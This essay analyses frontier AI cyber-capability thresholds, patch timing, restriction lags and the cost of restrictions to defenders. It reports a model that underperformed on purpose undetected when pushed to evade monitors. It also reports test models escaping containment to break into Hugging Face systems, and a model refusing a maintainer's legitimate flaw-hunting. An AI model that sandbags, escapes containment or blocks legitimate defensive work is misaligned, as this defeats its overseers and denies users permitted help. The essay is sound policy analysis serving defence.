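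To meet the condition on zero-day exploits at OpenAI's Critical level, a model must find previously unknown flaws as well as exploit them. A model that turned every patch into a working exploit within an hour but never found a new flaw would not meet it. That model might still count as High, because "existing bottlenecks" could include exploit writing.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out that level. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, citing benchmark results and expert-led tests. In those tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer.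 It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

These examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to many critical systems. Astra also failed most of the medium and hard tasks in Irregular's tests, which suggests its capabilities are limited. AISI's later network test is more direct evidence for the threshold's condition on whole attacks. But the safeguards were off during that test, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes, so the result doesn't show what a user of the public product could do.

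In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Critical is the framework's highest level, so the rating can't distinguish these models from more capable successors.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often and added monitoring that can stop a task, and it initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring during development adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

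The 2025 framework doesn't define which safeguards are adequate for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, had already objected that the company hadn't worked out how it would respond to a model at this level. OpenAI paused some work, continued some under tighter controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient. Outsiders could have checked a complete halt more easily than that judgement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

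The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set the threshold at a model that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version changed this to a model whose help would add severe expected harm. Neither definition specifies a stage of an attack, but a tenfold cut in cost would in practice require progress at several stages. If exploits make up 30% of an attack's cost, for example, eliminating that cost reduces the total by a factor of only 1.4. A model that reached the threshold required stronger security and a review of misuse safeguards before release.

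Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. The policy mentioned phased release and tiered access as possible responses, and Anthropic used both for Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic researchers Xiao and colleagues see weaponization as the historical bottleneck.

All these thresholds depend on the model showing its full ability in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests that overcome this behaviour or for a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

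### A threshold at one stage

A developer could set the threshold at a single stage of an attack, for example at exploiting 40% of recently patched browser and operating-system flaws. The best argument for this is that attackers don't need a model that can carry out every stage. A criminal group whose members can already handle intrusion and extortion may need a model only to write exploits.

Tests of a single stage are also easy to repeat and can reveal a change in capability before any attack does. Anthropic needed only 21 Windows flaws to show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at gaining control.

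A capability threshold protects little if it covers the wrong stage of an attack. Most attackers copy public exploits rather than write their own, so a strict limit on exploit writing could delay the release of a useful model without affecting the most common attacks.

The exact number is also hard to justify. Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the flaws on Windows and 44% on Firefox. With the example's threshold of 40%, the choice of software would decide whether the model crossed it, even though the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

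### A threshold for the whole attack

If a model can take over a realistic network on its own, none of the stages it completed still requires a human expert. A developer who uses this ability as the threshold doesn't have to know which stage was the bottleneck. The threshold also catches a model that is only moderately good at each stage but persistent enough to connect them.

A threshold based on completed attacks may be reached too late to catch the risk from attackers who work with the model. Suppose a model succeeds at discovery 90% of the time, at weaponization 90% and at operations 10%. If these chances are independent, it completes about 8% of attacks alone. A team that can reliably handle operations would succeed in 81% of attacks with the model's help. The model would count as safe under a threshold of 50% for completed attacks, although it supplies nearly everything this team lacks.

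A model can also fail a simulated attack for a reason that matters little in other settings, as Mythos Preview did at first in AISI's industrial range. A threshold based on completed attacks should therefore count partial progress and include trials in which a person helps the model past an obstacle.

### Exploit time against patch time

A threshold could instead compare how soon a model produces an exploit with how soon users install the patch. This comparison has the clearest link to harm, because an exploit for a patched flaw works only on systems that still lack the patch. It also means vendors and users can reduce the danger by patching faster, without restricting the model.

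Suppose that every 30 days, half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive the patch. If *h* is this half-life in days, the share still unpatched on day *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

An exploit that appears on day 30 finds 50% of systems unpatched, while one that appears on day 1 finds 98%. To include the time after that, we add up the days each system remains unpatched once the exploit exists. For an exploit on day *e*, the average over all systems is

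later exposure = (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*e*/*h*)

With *h* = 30, later exposure rises from about 22 days per system to 42 when the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 30. Other patching speeds give very different results:

| Patching speed | Unpatched on day 1 | Unpatched on day 30 | Exposure, exploit on day 1 | Exposure, exploit on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in 7 days (Windows Autopatch) | 72% | Almost none | 2 days | Almost none |
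| Half every 30 days (assumed) | 98% | 50% | 42 days | 22 days |
| 90% in six months (slow company software) | 99% | 68% | 77 days | 53 days |
| Half every 87 days (Moody's median) | 99% | 79% | 125 days | 99 days |

An exploit that arrives 29 days earlier adds at most 29 days of exposure per system. At Moody's median patching time of 87 days, it adds about 26 days to the 99 days that those systems would have been exposed anyway. It adds only about two days for Windows devices with automatic updates, which would otherwise have had almost no exposure. Faster exploits therefore remove most of the protection that prompt patching used to give, though slow patchers never had much of it.

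The exponential curve is too optimistic for Windows on the first day. Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, releases patches to groups of devices in stages. Xiao and colleagues note that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any enrolled device received the patch. Some devices also need a restart, which Autopatch doesn't force until day 11. If no device were protected until then, an exploit on day 1 would mean ten days of exposure instead of two.

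Some systems never get patched. Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches found that organisations had fully patched only about 54% of flaws in internet-facing gateway devices over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. If the other 46% stay exposed for the whole year, they alone add more than 150 days to the average exposure, whether the exploit arrives on day 1 or day 30. Restricting AI can't solve that problem, and replacing or disconnecting those devices would help more.

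With open-source software such as Firefox, attackers can start working on an exploit once the fix is public, before users can install it. For Firefox, the gap between the public fix and the release is 19 days. Suppose an exploit is ready after half a day, and every two days after the release, half of the users who haven't yet updated do so. The average user is then exposed for about 21 days, 18.5 of them before the release. If Mozilla cut the gap to seven days, the average exposure would fall to about nine days. Mozilla has already moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

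A threshold based on time has three weaknesses. It covers only flaws that already have a fix. It also depends on how quickly users patch, so a model could cross the threshold without changing if users became slower to update. And the ratio of exploit time to patch time can keep falling long after faster exploits stop adding much exposure. If users take 30 days to patch half of the vulnerable systems, cutting exploit time from one day to one hour makes the model 24 times faster but adds less than a day of exposure.

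The share of flaws a model can exploit matters too. Suppose people would have exploited all 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test on day 30, and Mythos Preview moves the exploits for eight of them up to day 1. At the assumed patching rate, this adds about 21 days of exposure for each of those eight flaws, or an average of about eight days across all 21 flaws. Added exposure per patched flaw is therefore a better basis for a threshold than the time of the fastest exploit.

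Even this measure assumes attackers use the exploit as soon as it exists. If mounting an attack takes another month, many systems will have the patch by then.

### Why attack records come late

Developers could avoid these assumptions by waiting for a change in recorded attacks. The case for waiting is reasonable, since recorded attacks have changed little while laboratory results have improved greatly. A developer who acts on tests alone may restrict defenders because of a danger that other obstacles are keeping small.

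But attackers must first get the model and learn to use it, and analysts must then follow recent flaws long enough to compare them fairly with older ones. If the flaws are published over four months and each is followed for 180 days, the results are complete about ten months after the first flaw was published. By then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have the same ability.

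A model's effect may also be hard to detect in these counts. VulnCheck counts about 200 quickly exploited flaws each half-year. If that number varies only by chance, as counts of independent events do, two half-years must differ by about 40 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A model that enabled 30 additional early attacks would probably go unnoticed.

Waiting is riskiest when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall copies people have downloaded. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still tighten access later, though it can't undo attacks that happened in the meantime.

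Safeguards that keep attackers from using a model also reduce the number of recorded attacks with it, so a low number doesn't prove that the safeguards were unnecessary. Attack records are therefore more useful for revising a threshold than for deciding when to first apply it. A developer could start with a restriction based on tests and set a date to relax it, unless new evidence from attacks, open models or patching justifies keeping it.

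### How long a restriction can help

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get the same ability elsewhere. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it only partly matched that model, so four months is a low estimate of the lag. Lbath and colleagues estimate the lag at eight months, based on twelve security benchmarks.

They find a longer lag on real software. Open-weight systems took 9.9 months to match the first system that could find flaws without human help and was right most of the time, and 13.7 months to match the accuracy of an expert. These estimates depend on a few early results. Removing the earliest source at either end could change the first figure to anywhere from 7.8 to 15.9 months and lower the second to as little as five. A benchmark lag of four to eight months is therefore a cautious planning estimate.

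Defenders can use that time to find, fix and patch flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that vendors in one large disclosure programme have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to fix a reported flaw in every year since 2016. Suppose defenders find a set of flaws on the first day of the restriction, fixes take a median of 119 days, and installation takes a median of 87 days after that. If both delays are exponential and independent, the share of vulnerable systems that have the patch grows like this:

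| Length of the restriction | Systems with the patch installed |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 20% |
| 8 months | 49% |
| 13.7 months | 77% |

If updates were automatic and nearly instant, about half of the systems would have the patch after four months, because the only delay would be the time to write the fix. A short restriction therefore helps browsers much more than equipment that waits months for maintenance. The calculation also favours defenders because it assumes that they find every flaw on the first day, when flaws found in the fourth month would get almost no protected time.

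OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. It proposes security requirements and investment to make use of this period. A restriction mainly postpones the same exposure unless vendors and users work faster during the window.

Competitors can close the window before open models do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Astra's safeguards reduce what attackers can get from it. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusal alone is a weak restriction because attackers can try repeatedly. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. This is not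 an estimate of how often misuse succeeds, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards that can detect repeated attempts.

Restrictions on customers also don't apply to the developer's own systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer may therefore need to contain a model before finishing the tests that determine its threshold. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation and monitoring during development as well as before release.

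### The cost to defenders

Defenders need many of the abilities that thresholds restrict. They search for flaws before attackers find them, and they try to trigger suspected flaws to check whether a report is correct. Sometimes they build a working exploit to learn how serious a flaw is. If AI refuses this work, a maintainer may have to confirm each report by hand.

Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy look for the rumoured flaw in cohttp, so he did the work with an open model instead. The restriction delayed a defender but would not have stopped an attacker who used the same open model.

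OpenAI expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including interruptions to work that isn't obviously related to security. Even an accurate filter can block more requests from defenders than from attackers if most requests are legitimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cyber requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 90 requests from attackers and 495 legitimate ones.

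Developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders more access. OpenAI does so through its Daybreak programme, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained specifically to find, confirm and fix vulnerabilities within limits the researcher sets. Such programmes favour large organisations that can prove who they are. A volunteer who alone maintains a library that many companies depend on may have more trouble getting access.

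Restricting the steps that defenders need least also helps. A proof of concept is often enough for a maintainer to confirm a report. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage in Anthropic's tests came later, in turning a crash into control of the software. An AI developer could therefore let its model help users trigger flaws in their own software but limit its help with complete exploits. This would preserve much of the defensive benefit, at least for flaws whose seriousness is clear.

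For other flaws, defenders need a working exploit. A full exploit test in February 2025 might have shown Ivanti that what it took for a product bug was critical. Vetted access should cover exploit testing, especially for vendors deciding how urgently to release a fix.

### How the bottleneck changes the threshold

The evidence doesn't yet settle which stage limits attackers. Until it does, a developer can join several conditions with "or", as OpenAI does, but attach different safeguards to each. Better evidence about the bottleneck would then show which condition to tighten and which to relax:

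| Constraint on attackers | Result that should trigger safeguards | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | The model exploits many new patches before most systems have installed them | Limit help with complete exploits and shorten the patch gap |
| Discovery | The model finds many new flaws in well-searched code at low cost | Give vendors early access and time to install fixes |
| Operations | The model attacks many defended networks with little human work | Monitor long agent sessions and attacks on many targets |

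If attackers are limited mainly by how fast they can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, a model should be able to trigger the strongest safeguards without finding zero-days. Mythos Preview's results on n-days, which are already disclosed vulnerabilities, would matter more than whether it met OpenAI's Critical condition. The threshold should count exploits that give an attacker control, not those that only cause a crash, and should use a realistic patching rate for each type of software. A restriction could end earlier for products that update within a day than for hospital equipment that is patched during scheduled maintenance.

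If finding flaws is what limits attackers, the speed of exploiting known flaws should count for less in setting the threshold. The threshold should depend on how many confirmed flaws the model finds per dollar in code that people and older tools have already searched. Early access for vendors would be the main safeguard, and developers should judge it by how many fixes are installed rather than how many flaws are found. Withholding help with writing exploits would do less good, particularly for flaws that take little work to exploit, such as missing authentication.

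If operations are what limits attackers, developers could relax limits on finding and triggering flaws, the capabilities defenders use most. The relevant test would measure how many networks one person can attack with the model while defenders try to stop the attacks. Safeguards would need to track behaviour across sessions and accounts, since each step of a large campaign may look like ordinary administration. These safeguards would still not detect attackers who run open models on their own computers, so targeted organisations would also need to detect and contain intrusions faster.
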